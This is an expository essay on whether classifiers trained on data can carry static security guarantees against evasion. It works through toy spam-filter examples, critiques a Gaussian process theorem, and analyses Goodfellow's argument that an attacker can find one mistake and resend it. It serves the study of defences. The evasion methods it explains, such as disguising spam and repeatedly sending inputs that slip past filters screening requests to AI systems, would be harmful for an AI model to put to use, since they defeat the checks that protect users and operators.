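# Whether learning and static security guarantees conflict in classifiers trained on data

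## What a classifier trained on data can promise about hostile inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or network traffic into normal use and intrusion. For many tasks nobody can write the rule down, so engineers let an algorithm derive it from examples. They collect a training set of inputs labelled with their correct classes, and the algorithm picks a rule that fits. The rule is useful because it generalises, meaning it also assigns classes, rightly or wrongly, to inputs outside the training set. Engineers count its mistakes on a separate test set that the algorithm did not use to pick the rule.

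Spam filters and intrusion detectors have opponents who write some of the inputs. An evasion attack is an input that someone chooses or alters after training so that the classifier gives it the wrong class. Engineers would like to rule out such attacks before deployment. A static guarantee is a security promise they make at that point about a classifier whose rule will not change afterwards, and it should hold against any attacker within stated limits. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) argued in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* that learning and static guarantees are opposed. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the guarantee, because the word covers at least four different promises.

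### Two assumptions and how an attacker breaks them

Most learning methods assume that all examples, in training and in use, are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, or are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). If this holds, the error rate on a large test set is a good estimate of the error rate after deployment. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, point out that the usual ways of choosing and checking a rule, such as picking the one with the fewest training errors, depend on the examples being identically distributed.

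An attacker who alters inputs breaks the assumption that they come from the same distribution as the training data. In an example from Biggio and colleagues, a spammer learns that a filter reacts to the word "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead. The filter then receives messages from a distribution that its training set did not sample.

An attacker can break the independence assumption without altering any input. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes an attacker who submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, then sends copies of that input. The difficulty of this attack depends on the setting. Someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition camera at a guarded door risks arrest with each failure, unless the system is on sale and the attacker can rehearse on a private copy. Uploading fake images from anonymous accounts is easier, because the attacker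 can watch which ones a detector flags and loses nothing when it flags them.

An input may also belong to none of the classifier's classes. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes an insurer's model with three outputs, high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. The model must return one of the three even when the patient is merely nearsighted. The obvious remedy is abstention, in which the classifier assigns no class to the input. Grosse and colleagues call this rejection.

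A fixed classifier keeps the same decision rule after deployment. The rule may include chance, so a filter that blocks a certain kind of message with probability 0.9 is fixed as long as that probability stays the same. A filter that stores the messages it receives and treats repeats differently is a changing defence. Engineers usually freeze their models because, as Goodfellow notes, further training is unreliable and can ruin a model that worked.

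### A spam filter with two features

Suppose a filter counts the number *s* of sales phrases ("limited offer") and the number *g* of work words ("meeting", "invoice") in each message. A message's true label is the class that an ideal judge, which the papers call an oracle, would give it. Suppose the oracle labels a message spam exactly when it has four or more sales phrases, whatever else it contains. The engineers don't know this rule, and their algorithm has instead learned to label a message spam if *s* is greater than *g*.

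A message at (6, 2), with six sales phrases and two work words, is spam, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds four work words, the message moves to (6, 6) and the filter lets it in. The judge would still call it spam, so the attack succeeds. If the spammer instead cuts four sales phrases, the message moves to (2, 2) and the filter also lets it in, but this is not an attack because the judge would agree that the message is not spam.

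A third route is to cut two sales phrases and add two work words, which gives (4, 4). This message is also spam that the classifier lets in. Whether this is a smaller change than going to (6, 6) depends on how distance is measured. Grosse and colleagues list three common measures. L0 counts the features that changed, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

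| Change from (6, 2) | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| to (6, 6) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| to (4, 4) | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |

None of these measures reflects how much the change hurts the spammer, who loses customers by cutting sales phrases but loses little by adding work words. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* uses a cost function that multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's weight and adds the results. With a weight of 3 for sales phrases and 1 for work words, the move to (4, 4) has a cost of 8 and the move to (6, 6) has a cost of 4.

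The perturbation budget is the largest change by an attacker that a guarantee covers, measured by a stated distance. From here on the distance is L∞, so a budget of 1 lets the spammer raise or lower each count by at most one.

Suppose every hundred messages contain 50 legitimate ones at (1, 5) and 50 spam messages, of which 40 lie at (6, 2), 8 at (6, 5) and 2 at (4, 9). Suppose also that the training set has ten messages, all at (1, 5) or (6, 2). A random draw of ten misses both rarer kinds of spam about one time in three. The filter classifies 98 of every hundred messages correctly.

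### Four promises

The narrowest promise is the *training-ball guarantee*, that every input within a set distance of a training point gets that point's class. The filter satisfies it at a radius of 1. Any message that close to (6, 2) has at least five sales phrases and at most three work words, so *s* exceeds *g*, and the same check works around (1, 5). But the guarantee covers only messages near those in the training set. Adding one work word moves a spam message from (6, 5) to (6, 6) and into the inbox without violating the guarantee. The engineers also can't widen the radius freely, because at a radius of 3 the two neighbourhoods overlap, and a message at (4, 3) would have to be both spam and legitimate.

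A *per-input certificate* is a proof that the classifier's output does not change within a stated distance of one given input, whether or not that input was in the training set. For this filter the proof is one line of arithmetic. A budget of *r* can shift the difference *s* − *g* by at most 2*r*, and at (6, 2) the difference is 4, so no change within distance 1 can flip the output. Such proofs are much harder for large neural networks, and a family of certified classifiers is built to supply them. A certificate establishes that the output is stable, not that it is correct. At (4, 9), for example, the difference is −5, so a valid certificate shows that the output is "legitimate" everywhere within distance 1, even though the message is spam.

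*Robust error* is the share of inputs from the data distribution that an attacker can get misclassified by a change within the budget, so it depends on both the true label and the distribution. With a budget of 1, the spammer can get all 8 messages at (6, 5) past the filter but none of the 40 at (6, 2). The 2 at (4, 9) get through unchanged. Robust error is therefore 10 per cent, against an ordinary error of 2 per cent. With a budget of 2, the spammer can also move the messages at (6, 2) to (4, 4), so all spam gets through and robust error is 50 per cent.

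A designer who promises to keep robust error below some figure is making a promise about an average over ordinary mail. Goodfellow objects that this is not a true worst case, because the starting points are still drawn at random from natural data and only the alteration is hostile. The objection applies even to the toy filter. A spammer who sends unaltered spam from the stream above gets one message in 25 through on average. Once the spammer knows which message got through, he can send copies of it that get through every time, and the robust error is still 10 per cent.

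The widest promise is the *complete guarantee*, that no input is accepted with the wrong class. It does not depend on an attack budget or a distribution of inputs. Abstention makes it attainable, since an input left without a class is not accepted with a wrong one. But a filter that abstains on every input also meets the guarantee and is useless, so the guarantee is meaningful only together with the share of ordinary inputs on which the classifier abstains. The harm done by abstaining also depends on the application. Goodfellow remarks that a spam filter can treat doubtful messages as spam, while in some other applications the model may have no way to abstain.

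Later promises are wider in scope than earlier ones but do not imply them, as three more filters for the same mail show. All entries use a distance of 1.

| Filter | Training-ball guarantee | Certificate at (4, 9) | Robust error | Complete guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam if *s* > *g* | kept | yes, for the wrong class | 10% | broken |
| Spam if *s* ≥ 4 | kept | none | 0% | kept |
| Everything legitimate | broken | yes, for the wrong class | 50% | broken |
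| Class only within distance 1 of a training message, otherwise abstain | kept | yes, but for abstention | 0%, with 10% of mail left unclassified | kept |

The second filter uses the judge's own rule, so it classifies every possible message correctly. It still cannot be certified at (4, 9), because removing one sales phrase there changes the true label, and the output should change too. Even a perfect classifier cannot have a certificate of fixed radius at every input if two classes touch. The fourth filter gets its complete guarantee by refusing a tenth of the mail. That guarantee also depends on the engineers' assumption that no message within distance 1 of a training message has a different true label, which the ten examples do not establish.

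### Why the examples cannot choose the rule

The rules *s* > *g* and *s* ≥ 4 both fit all ten training messages. An algorithm that looks only at sales phrases and puts its threshold halfway between 1 and 6 learns the judge's rule, *s* ≥ 4, while one that gives both counts equal weight learns the leaky rule, *s* > *g*. The two algorithms differ in their bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another apart from consistency with the examples. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that every learning algorithm needs a bias. Loosely, for any two algorithms, the first makes fewer errors outside the training set on as many possible targets as the second does. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this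 with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of bowl. For someone who has tasted six kinds, there are four possible ways to label the other two as tasty or not. Any prediction about those two gets both labels right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases and neither right in one, so the average error is one half whatever the method.

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't prove that attacks must succeed. Its average accuracy of one half comes from giving every possible labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the examples already seen then carry no information about the rest. The theorem applies equally to ordinary accuracy, yet spam filters are accurate because real mail has regularities that happen to suit their designers' biases. The theorem still matters for security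 because a guarantee about inputs far from the training set depends on an assumption about how the labels continue there. A test set checks that assumption for ordinary mail, but it does so much less well for the unusual inputs an attacker will look for, because ordinary mail rarely resembles them.

### Where the question comes from

Many papers date research on such attacks to 2014, when image-recognition networks were found to fail on pictures with changes too small to see. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, date it to ten years earlier, with work on spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which each changed feature has a cost to the spammer, who stops when the disguise costs more than it earns. They worked out the lowest-cost disguise against a standard filter, and then a filter designed to counter that disguise.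 They also explained that methods for slowly drifting data do not solve the problem, because those methods let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier. They proposed to keep adapting the filter, offered no guarantee for a fixed one, and assumed that each side knows the other's costs. Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it.

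*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) separates attacks that corrupt the training data from attacks that probe a finished classifier. It also describes a "tension" between expressivity and constraint, in which a learner that relies less on built-in assumptions and more on the data adapts better but is easier to attack. At one extreme is the lookup table, which stores the training examples with their labels and cannot generalise. Grosse and colleagues claimed a similar conflict twelve years later, but the older argument lends theirs little support because it mainly concerns a different attacker. Barreno and colleagues worried mostly about an attacker who feeds the learner bad examples, and their one formal result bounds the effort such an attacker needs. Grosse and colleagues assumed correctly labelled training data and an attacker who arrives after training.

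"Can machine learning be secure?" has no single answer, since even the toy filter meets one promise and fails another on the same mail. A usable version must specify the promise, with its distance and budget. It must also specify whether the classifier's rule is fixed, whether the classifier may abstain, and what bias it uses to generalize from the examples. Finally, it must specify how many examples there are and how far apart the true classes lie. The question is then which of the four promises a designer can truthfully make, and on what data, for a fixed classifier that assigns classes beyond its training set.

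## The Gaussian process argument that learning and a fixed guarantee exclude each other

Grosse and colleagues started from a classifier much like the last filter in the table above, which gives a class only within a set distance of a training message and abstains everywhere else. They concluded that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method of prediction, behaves this way only if it learns nothing. They chose Gaussian processes because a trained one predicts with an explicit formula that includes every training point, so they could reason about the formula directly. This is much harder with a deep neural network.

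### How a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over possible functions (*Gaussian Processes*, 2019), whereas many other methods, including linear regression and neural networks, choose the form of a function in advance and fit its parameters to the data. The designer sets the distribution through a similarity function *k*, also called a covariance function or kernel. In the simplest versions, *k* equals 1 for two identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The designer assumes that the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and that *k* gives the covariance of each pair of outputs. Similar inputs will then probably have similar outputs.

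The similarities between all pairs of training points make up the covariance matrix *K*, which has 1s on its diagonal. Let *y* be the list of training labels, with +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The expected output at a new input *x*, called the predictive mean, is

*p*(*x*) = *w*₁ *k*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *w*ₙ *k*(*x*, *x*ₙ), with weights *w* = *K*⁻¹ *y*.

The inverse matrix *K*⁻¹ accounts for overlap between training points. Two nearby points of the same class carry much the same information, so each gets less weight than it would alone. If all training points have zero similarity to one another, *K* is the identity matrix and each point's weight is its label.

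A parameter called the lengthscale, *ℓ*, controls how fast similarity falls with distance. The most common similarity function, the RBF kernel, is exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²) for two inputs at distance *d*. With a short lengthscale, each training point influences a small area and the output changes steeply. A long lengthscale spreads the influence and flattens the output.

A similarity function that decreases in a straight line is easier to work by hand. One example is max(0, 1 − *d*/*s*), which drops to exactly 0 at distance *s*, so *s* acts as the lengthscale. With *s* = 1.2 and two training points on a line, at 0 and 1, both labelled +1, the points' similarity to each other is 1 − 1/1.2 = 1/6, and each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1/6) = 6/7. The midpoint, 0.5, has a similarity of 1 − 0.5/1.2 = 7/12 to each of them, so its output is 2 × 6/7 × 7/12 = 1.0. The output is 1.0 everywhere from 0 to 1, and it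 falls to 0 at a distance of 1.2 beyond either end.

For classification, another function converts the output to a probability between 0 and 1. Grosse and colleagues left this step out of their proof because the probability indicates the same class as the output.

### A classifier that an attacker cannot fool

Their secure classifier assumes that no input in the ball of radius ρ around a training point *x*ᵢ belongs to a different class from *x*ᵢ. It gives an input the class *y*ᵢ if the input lies in the ball around *x*ᵢ and abstains if the input lies in no ball. To make it output a different class, an attacker has to move an input into the ball of a training point from another class. By assumption, every input in that ball really belongs to that other class, so the new label is correct. The classifier therefore satisfies the training-ball guarantee and, because it abstains outside the balls,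 the complete guarantee.

As Grosse and colleagues point out, the rule amounts to copying the class of the nearest training point if that point is close enough. They also count the constant classifier, which gives every input the same class, as a special case with one training point and an infinite radius. But an infinite radius satisfies the assumption only if there is no second class. No attacker can change the output of a spam filter that lets everything through, but the filter misclassifies the half of the toy mail stream that is spam.

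They argue that a Gaussian process behaves like the secure classifier under two conditions. It must be able to abstain when its output is weak, and no input may have a positive similarity to more than one training point. Under this no-overlap condition, at most one term of the sum is nonzero, so the output is the similarity to a single training point multiplied by that point's label. A threshold on the output then limits the distance from that training point.

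The no-overlap condition also makes *K* the identity matrix, because each training point has a similarity of 1 to itself and so cannot have any to another. Grosse and colleagues write that such a matrix "does not allow any learning". When they say that the process generalises, they mean that training points jointly influence some predictions, which happens if the condition fails.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

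According to the published theorem, either *K* is "similar to the identity matrix", or it differs from it, learning occurs, and the Gaussian process "potentially classifies" areas outside the balls. In the second case, some input would have a similarity below ρ to every training point but an output above ρ or below −ρ, so the process would assign it a class.

To prove this, Grosse and colleagues begin with the class +1 and consider only inputs outside all the balls. The similarity of such an input to the training point *x*ᵢ is at most ρ, and they write it as ρ − κᵢ. They then bound the output by

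*p* ≤ Σᵢ (ρ − κᵢ) · [*K*⁻¹]ᵢ · 1,

where [*K*⁻¹]ᵢ is the sum of the column for *x*ᵢ in the inverse matrix and the final 1 is the label. Next they pick the input outside the balls that makes this sum largest. If its output reaches ρ, the process classifies something outside the balls. If not, no other input outside the balls can reach ρ either, and the process "is still secure". The largest output cannot be negative, because far from the data every similarity is 0 and so is the output. The same steps with the smallest output deal with the class −1.

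These alternatives hold for any classifier that compares an output with a threshold, since the largest output outside the balls either reaches the threshold or does not. To establish that learning and security exclude each other, the proof would also have to show that the secure outcome occurs only when *K* is the identity. The published proof does not show this, and the word "potentially" in the theorem allows for a Gaussian process that learns and stays secure.

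### How the claim changed between versions

In the first version, from 2018, Grosse and colleagues presented the result as a choice between a classifier that is secure and one that generalises. The theorem is stronger in the versions before publication than in the published paper. In those earlier versions, learning either "involves classifying" areas outside the balls or brings no improvement over an identity matrix. One of them still draws a cautious conclusion, that generalisation leads to classification in areas which "might enable" attacks. Although the published theorem is weaker, the published paper concludes more strongly that generalisation "enables" attacks at test time and that "any learned GP is vulnerable".

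The long version also includes a definition of evasion that the published paper omits. Under this definition, an attack succeeds only if the classifier's output changes while a labelling oracle still assigns the altered input its original class. The published paper defines evasion as finding the smallest change that alters the output, with no oracle. By that definition, an attacker who turns a spam message into a genuine invoice has succeeded, even though this change counts as harmless in the argument for the secure classifier.

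The published version also requires a similarity function with compact support, meaning one that is exactly 0 beyond some distance. This fixes a gap in the earlier versions, which required only that similarity approach 0 as distance grows, as it does with the RBF kernel. RBF similarity is never exactly 0, so the no-overlap condition fails as soon as there are two training points. With compact support, the secure classifier can be an exact special case of a Gaussian process. The change also makes the theorem less relevant to the evasion experiments, in which Grosse and colleagues attacked Gaussian processes that used the RBF kernel.

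### The two-point example at five lengthscales

The function max(0, 1 − *d*/*s*) has compact support, so it is a valid test case for the theorem. Suppose the process assigns a class when its output is above 0.7 or below −0.7 and abstains otherwise. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of 0.3*s*, so the balls have that radius. The training points are again 0 and 1, both labelled +1.

| *s* | *K* | No-overlap condition | Ball radius | Output at 0.5 | Classifies outside the balls |
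|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | identity | holds | 0.15 | 0 | no |
| 0.6 | identity | fails | 0.18 | 0.33 | no |
| 0.8 | identity | fails | 0.24 | 0.75 | yes |
| 1.2 | not identity | fails | 0.36 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2.0 | not identity | fails | 0.60 | 1.0 | no |

At *s* = 1.2 the example behaves as the theorem suggests. The midpoint is 0.5 from both training points, outside the balls, which reach only 0.36, but its output is 1.0 and it gets a class.

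At *s* = 0.8 the two training points have no similarity to each other, so *K* is the identity, which Grosse and colleagues take to mean that there is no learning. The midpoint still has a similarity of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 to each of them. These similarities add up to 0.75, and the process classifies the midpoint even though it lies outside both balls. An identity matrix is thus a weaker requirement than the no-overlap condition, because it only concerns similarities between training points, while the condition covers every input that an attacker might send. Grosse and colleagues restate the condition as if the two were equivalent, and the theorem uses the weaker one.

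The last row is an example of the proof's secure outcome with a matrix that is not the identity. The similarity between the training points is 0.5, and each gets a weight of 2/3. The midpoint now lies inside both balls. Beyond either end of the pair, the output drops below 0.7 at a distance of 0.45, while the balls extend to 0.60, so the process classifies nothing outside them. However, the designer must now make a stronger assumption and be confident that the true label stays the same out to 0.60 from each training point.

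A separate problem is that the bound in the proof can fail when the training data contain both classes. If *s* is again 1.2 but the label of the point at 1 changes to −1, the weights become 1.2 and −1.2. They are larger in magnitude than before because each point has to offset the influence of the other. An input at −0.45 has a similarity of 0.625 to the point at 0 and none to the point at 1, so its output is 0.75. This exceeds the bound, which gives every training point the label +1 and is only 0.625 × 6/7 = 0.54. The theorem's conclusion still holds in this example, since −0.45 is outside both balls and the classifier assigns it a class. But a designer could not rely on the bound to check that a classifier trained on two classes is secure.

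### Extrapolation and error

When a Gaussian process classifies an input outside the balls, it extrapolates from its examples. The resulting label is wrong only if it differs from the input's true label. The theorem has no premise about true labels outside the balls, so it cannot establish that any of these inputs is misclassified.

For example, we can keep *s* = 1.2 and the two positive training points at 0 and 1, and add a negative one at 4, which is too far away to share any input with the others. The process then assigns +1 to inputs between −0.22 and 1.22, assigns −1 to inputs between 3.64 and 4.36, and abstains on everything else. If the true class changes at 2.5, every class it assigns is correct, so an attacker cannot get a wrong answer accepted with any input. This learned Gaussian process is therefore not vulnerable to evasion. It keeps the complete guarantee even though *K* is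 not the identity and it classifies inputs between 0.36 and 0.64, which lie outside all the balls.

If the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 belonged to the negative class, the same process would be wrong about all of them, and nothing in its training data would show it. The ball assumption doesn't help, because it doesn't cover those inputs. It is true that outside the balls a designer has to rely on a bias, as with any learning algorithm. But that need comes from having a limited number of examples, and the secure classifier shares it, since its radius is an assumption about labels that nobody has observed.

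The no-overlap condition separates every training point from every other, including points of its own class, but only separation between the classes would help. In the three-point example, the two positive points jointly determine the output between them, which does no harm because they have the same label. Trouble could arise where points of opposite classes influence the output at the same input. A designer could instead require only that no input have a positive similarity to training points of different classes. Training points of the same class could then still have positive similarity to one another, so *K* would not have to be the identity.

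In one of the longer versions of their paper, Grosse and colleagues describe a more serious conflict that the published version leaves out. Generalisation may also cause errors inside a ball, because several examples of one class can outweigh a single example of the other and push the class boundary into that example's ball. Inputs in the ball but across the boundary are then misclassified by the designer's own assumption, whatever the correct labels in unexplored areas. They illustrate this with a drawing, but the theorem does not cover it, and it would not happen in every Gaussian process that learns. In the example with one positive and one negative point at *s* = 1.2, the output between the points is 1 − 2*x*, which stays positive up to the midpoint, beyond the edge of the positive ball at 0.36. The process therefore misclassifies no inputs in that ball, although it abstains on some.

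The theorem covers only processes that abstain when the output is weak, but a Gaussian process also gives a measure of its uncertainty, the predictive variance. If the similarity function equals 1 for identical inputs and the model assumes no noise in the labels, the variance is 0 at a training point and 1 at an input with no similarity to any training point. In the two-point example at *s* = 1.2, the variance is 0.42 at the midpoint, although the output there is as strong as at the training points. Grosse and colleagues remark, in discussing another attack, that a high variance always implies a large distance from the training data. A designer who wanted the process to abstain in the gap could therefore have it abstain when the variance is high as well as when the output is weak.

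### What counts as learning

The theorem also depends on an unusual definition of "learning". Grosse and colleagues count only the joint influence of several training points as learning. By this definition, a method that copies the class of the nearest example never learns, however many examples it has. The secure classifier does generalise in the ordinary sense, because it assigns a class to every new input that falls in a ball.

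Such a method can still improve with data. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the balls have a radius of 0.1. An input at least 0.1 from both ends has a 0.2 chance of lying in any one training point's ball, so the chance that it lies in none of *n* balls is 0.8ⁿ. On average, the secure classifier therefore abstains on about 33 per cent of these inputs with 5 training points and about 1 per cent with 20, and it never assigns a class outside a ball. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited samples it might cover the whole distribution of the data, and they restrict their analysis to finite samples. Later work on nearest-neighbour rules examines what happens as the number of samples grows.

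A finite sample may cover very little of the input space when inputs have many features. If each input has ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.1 in L∞ distance covers about one ten-millionth of the space, so twenty examples would leave almost everything unclassified. Real data usually occupy only a small part of the space, so this figure is pessimistic, but low coverage is why engineers want methods that extrapolate. The secure classifier can assign classes to new inputs, but it may need too many examples to be useful.

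### One symbol for three quantities

The definition of the secure classifier uses ρ as a radius, so a larger ρ makes the classifier accept more inputs. The theorem uses ρ first as a threshold on similarity and then as a threshold on the output, so a larger ρ makes the classifier accept fewer. This inconsistency matters little under the no-overlap condition, because the output then equals the similarity to one training point, apart from its sign, and each level of similarity corresponds to a distance.

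Without that condition, the three quantities no longer coincide. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this in one of the longer versions, where they write that the threshold can no longer be interpreted as a radius around an individual point when *K* is not the identity. But the theorem compares the area where the output passes the threshold with the balls in exactly that case. Some of the mismatch it reports may come from using one number for both the threshold and the radius.

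The two-point example at *s* = 1.2 has a mismatch of this kind. The ball around 0 extends to −0.36, but the process stops giving a class at −0.22, because the weight of each training point is now 6/7 instead of 1. It therefore breaks the training-ball guarantee by abstaining on part of the ball. Setting the output threshold separately fixes this. At −0.36 the output is 6/7 × 0.7 = 0.6, so if the process accepts outputs of 0.6 and above, it classifies every input in both balls correctly. The guarantee then holds with a matrix that is not the identity.

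The rule for abstaining has a related slip. In the text of the long version, the process should reject an input when its similarity to the nearest training point is ρ or less, but the formula rejects outputs between −1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The two agree only at ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 0.7, the formula rejects only outputs between −0.3 and 0.3, so at *s* = 0.6 the process would accept the midpoint, whose output is 0.33, while the rule in the text would reject it. A designer can avoid such slips by setting separately named thresholds for distance, similarity and output. The general idea of the secure classifier still holds after the correction.

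### Assumptions and later work

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume finite samples, correct training labels and the same radius for every ball. If the safe radius differs from point to point, they use the smallest. One pair of nearby examples with opposite labels then sets the radius for the entire data set, and every additional example may reduce it further. They also allow a designer to delete training points to satisfy the no-overlap condition, but this makes the classifier abstain more often.

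The secure classifier depends heavily on correct labels because it cannot weigh one example against another. One of the longer versions notes that if an attacker inserts a single point into the training data, the classifier gives that point's label to everything in the ball around it. In a Gaussian process that has learned from many examples, surrounding points of the other class can outweigh the false one. The joint influence that counts against security in the theorem can therefore protect against an attacker who tampers with the training data.

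The theorem also does not rule out per-input certificates. In the two-point example at *s* = 1.2, the output cannot change by more than 2 × 6/7 ÷ 1.2 = 1.43 per unit of distance. If an input has an output of 1.0, moving it by up to 0.2 therefore keeps the output above 0.7 and the class the same. The Gaussian process has learned and still has a fixed guarantee, though only that its answer is stable.

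Researchers have derived guarantees for less trivial Gaussian processes. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents a formal method for analysing their predictions with respect to adversarial examples. Smith, Grosse and Backes, the three researchers behind the theorem, did similar work in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (2023). They studied an attacker who can alter a few of an input's features to turn a confident classification into a confident error. The paper with the theorem already mentions, among related work, that Gaussian process classification makes it possible to bound vulnerability to evasion. A bound on how often or how easily an attack succeeds is weaker than a guarantee that none will, but it is still a static guarantee.

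No later paper seems to have extended or disputed the theorem. Grosse and colleagues may not have regarded it as their main result, since their conference slides cover only the experiments.

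## Arguments that any fixed decision rule can be exploited

If a learned classifier gets an input wrong and its rule never changes, an attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly and get the same wrong answer each time. Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point. The Gaussian process theorem does not establish that a learned classifier has a weak point, but Apostol Vassilev has more recently tried to prove that one always exists in the filters that screen requests to AI systems.

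### One mistake, used repeatedly

An attacker needs no skill to find a classifier's first mistake, because submitting ordinary, unaltered inputs is enough. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) called this the test set attack in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Goodfellow, a coauthor, later worked out how much damage the attacker can do by sending only copies of the misclassified input from then on.

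Suppose the classifier gets a share *r* of ordinary inputs wrong and the attacker can submit *m* inputs. Each new input has a chance *r* of being a mistake, so finding the first one takes 1/*r* attempts on average. The remaining *m* − 1/*r* inputs are copies, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. The error rate under attack is therefore about

(*m* − 1/*r*)/*m*.

Goodfellow's example is a classifier with a 2 per cent error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. An attacker who can submit 10,000 images needs about 50 attempts to find one that the classifier gets wrong, and then submits that image another 9,950 times. This raises the error rate to about 99.5 per cent.

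To keep the attacked error down to 5 per cent, the formula requires 1/*r* to be 9,500, so *r* must be roughly 10⁻⁴. This is the figure Goodfellow gives, but it is too lenient. The formula assumes that the first mistake always turns up after exactly the average wait. When that wait is nearly as long as the whole attack, some attackers find a mistake early and send thousands of copies, while others find none. The average over all possible waiting times is

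1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ)/(*rm*),

which is 37 per cent for *r* = 10⁻⁴ and *m* = 10,000. Bringing it down to 5 per cent takes an *r* of about 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in 100,000 inputs. The attacker then has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any mistake, and if he does, it comes about halfway through on average. Even this classifier is safe only for a while. Against an attacker who can submit a million inputs, its average error is 90 per cent.

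Goodfellow thinks that for many tasks even the best possible deterministic classifier has an error rate above 10⁻⁴. This can happen when the correct answer depends on facts missing from the input, such as whether the recipient of an email asked for it. If an ideal judge could label every input from its content alone, the best possible rule would make no mistakes. In the toy spam example, the rule *s* ≥ 4 has an error rate of zero, so an attacker searching for a misclassified input would never find one.

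The attack also requires the attacker to learn the result of each attempt and to be satisfied with any mistake. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a spammer who wants to get a particular message through from one who is content with any message. Goodfellow makes a similar point about attackers who need a specific wrong class. He roughly estimates the effect by dividing *r* by the number of classes, so with ten classes the search in his example takes 500 attempts instead of 50. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a class, the attack hardly works even on an undefended system.

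However, attackers don't have to draw their inputs from ordinary data. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. They drew a line at a random angle across each image, which leaves the digit readable, and needed a median of six queries to find an error. The relevant *r* is the error rate on whatever inputs the attacker can produce, and the error rate on a test set may be much lower.

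This arithmetic applies to any rule that makes mistakes, whether it was learned from data or written by hand. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about hostile inputs in general, which can also fool hand-crafted programs and human guards. They argue instead for studying learned classifiers because these fail in ways that are hard to foresee and that a test on ordinary data may not reveal.

### Fixed randomness and fixed abstention

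A classifier that answers partly at random does not repeat its mistakes reliably. If it gets an input *x* wrong with probability *r*ₓ, an attacker who keeps sending *x* has a long-run success rate of *r*ₓ. Because a first success may be luck, the attacker has to send promising inputs several times to estimate how often each one works, and decide when to stop looking for a better one. This slows the attack, but if some wrong class is more likely than the right one at even a single input, the attacker can eventually find that input and succeed with it more than half the time.

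Goodfellow concludes that fixed randomness cannot bring the attacked error below 50 per cent unless *r* is zero. Here *r* has to mean the share of inputs at which the most likely output is wrong. If the right class is always the most likely one, the attacked error can be lower, though it is still above zero. A filter that blocks a certain kind of spam with probability 0.9 lets through about one copy in ten, however long the spammer keeps sending, so he can get each message delivered by sending about ten copies. The filter would be immune to repetition only if it blocked this spam with probability 1, and then it would not be random on those messages.

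Abstention helps only to the extent that it removes mistakes. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier abstains on nine in ten of the images it would otherwise misclassify. Its rate of accepted mistakes falls from 0.02 to 0.002, so the attacker needs 500 attempts instead of 50. With 10,000 attempts, the attacked error is still 95 per cent.

In both cases, the attack fails completely only if the classifier accepts no wrong answers. A fixed classifier can meet this condition, which is the complete guarantee. For example, the toy filter that abstains on messages more than distance 1 from its training messages meets it if its assumption about nearby labels is true. The repeated-mistake argument therefore applies only to fixed classifiers that make mistakes. In practice, most do, since Gilmer and colleagues found a nonzero test error in every defence they surveyed.

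### Fewer errors or a classifier that changes

Gilmer and colleagues used the test set attack to criticise research on defences against small alterations. Many of these defences increase the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes the attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues recommended instead reducing errors on ordinary data and on inputs with noise and other common distortions, because they expected a classifier that is wrong over more of the input space to be easier to attack.

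Goodfellow disagreed in a subsection of the same paper, arguing that the volume of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. One standard attack uses the classifier's gradients to compute a single altered version of each input. These altered inputs have zero volume, yet an undefended classifier gets most of them wrong. He also thought that designers should weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack according to how often they expect attackers. In an example from his earlier work with two colleagues, one hardened classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

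By 2019 he thought that a fixed classifier could not solve the problem, because for any *r* above zero the error rate under attack approaches 100 per cent as *m* grows. The choice between the two remedies depends on whether the designer can limit *m*. An error rate of 10⁻⁵ is good protection if an attacker can make only a few hundred attempts before someone notices, but not if the classifier runs in a public service that answers anonymous queries for years.

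The defender of a fixed classifier also has to move first. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker commits to a method first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them. Changing the classifier after deployment gives the defender back part of this advantage.

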